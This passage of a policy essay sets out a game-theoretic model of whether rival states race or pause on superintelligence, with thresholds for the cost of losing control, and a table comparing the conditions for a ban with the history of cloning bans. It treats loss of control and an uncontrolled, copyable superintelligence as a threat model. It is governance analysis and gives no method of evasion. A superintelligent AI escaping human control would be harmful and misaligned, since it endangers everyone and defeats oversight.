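When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race, although both would be better off if both paused. When C is 4, a state does best by copying its rival. A mutual pause and a mutual race are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. When C is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races.

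In the model, a state that keeps a mutual pause has an expected value of 0.5, and a state that cheats has an expected value of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Cheating no longer does better than pausing once C reaches about 1.6. For a state to pause while its rival races, C has to reach about 8.9.

These thresholds depend on the other assumptions. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for keeping a mutual pause drops from 1.6 to 0.8. An uneven race makes agreement harder for the weaker side. If one state would win 73% of the time when both made the same choice, it would keep a mutual pause at any C above about 0.4, but its rival would do so only above 2.8.

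Self-interest therefore does not always favour racing, at least in this model. A government that thought losing control would be several times worse than losing the race would have good reason to agree to a pause and keep it. But both states keep competing during the model's "pause", slowly and safely, and each values it at 0.5 because one of them still wins in the end. It is therefore not really a prohibition. If both states instead stopped completely and valued that outcome at 0.5, and a state that cheated were certain to win, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.3.

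Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Both states share the same estimate of C, choose only once, and act like single people. Real governments have elections, and their leaders may disagree about the danger. The model also leaves out checking whether a rival has stopped, which matters most in the middle range, where the outcome depends on trust.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the new government institutes for testing AI. Most of this happened before 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order in January of that year, and the American position at the United Nations suggests that his government puts C fairly low or doubts that others would keep an agreement.

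### The conditions one by one

The table applies the seven conditions from the cloning comparison to superintelligence. It adds two tests from the history of cloning: whether people would settle the point they agree on separately from related disputes, and whether a ban could survive a single breach.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few who would lose money | Fails | Four companies are investing more than $700 billion in one year, and their investors and lenders expect returns from better systems. |
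| Agreement on the verdict | Partly holds | Most Americans oppose building superhuman AI until it is proven safe, but they prefer safety standards to a ban and are divided on whether creating AI is wrong. |
| Clear danger | Partly holds | Many experts fear a catastrophe, but they have no equivalent of the failure rates in cloned sheep, and their estimates differ enormously. |
| One identifiable act to forbid | Partly holds | Inspectors could find a large training run, but they could not tell from its size whether the result would be a superintelligence. |
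| An existing regulator | Partly holds | Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, but only if companies agree. It does not issue licences, as the embryo authority did. |
| No military or strategic value | Fails | Governments expect AI to bring economic and military power, and each fears that a rival will get it first. |
| A vivid event | Partly holds | The Hugging Face attack alarmed many governments, but people disagree about what it proved. |
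| Willingness to settle the agreed point separately | Partly holds | Voters prefer a ban to no regulation, but the American and British bills also restrict abilities that companies already sell. |
| A ban that can survive one breach | Fails | One cloned child would not endanger other people, but one uncontrolled superintelligence might endanger everyone, and anyone who obtained the files could copy it. |
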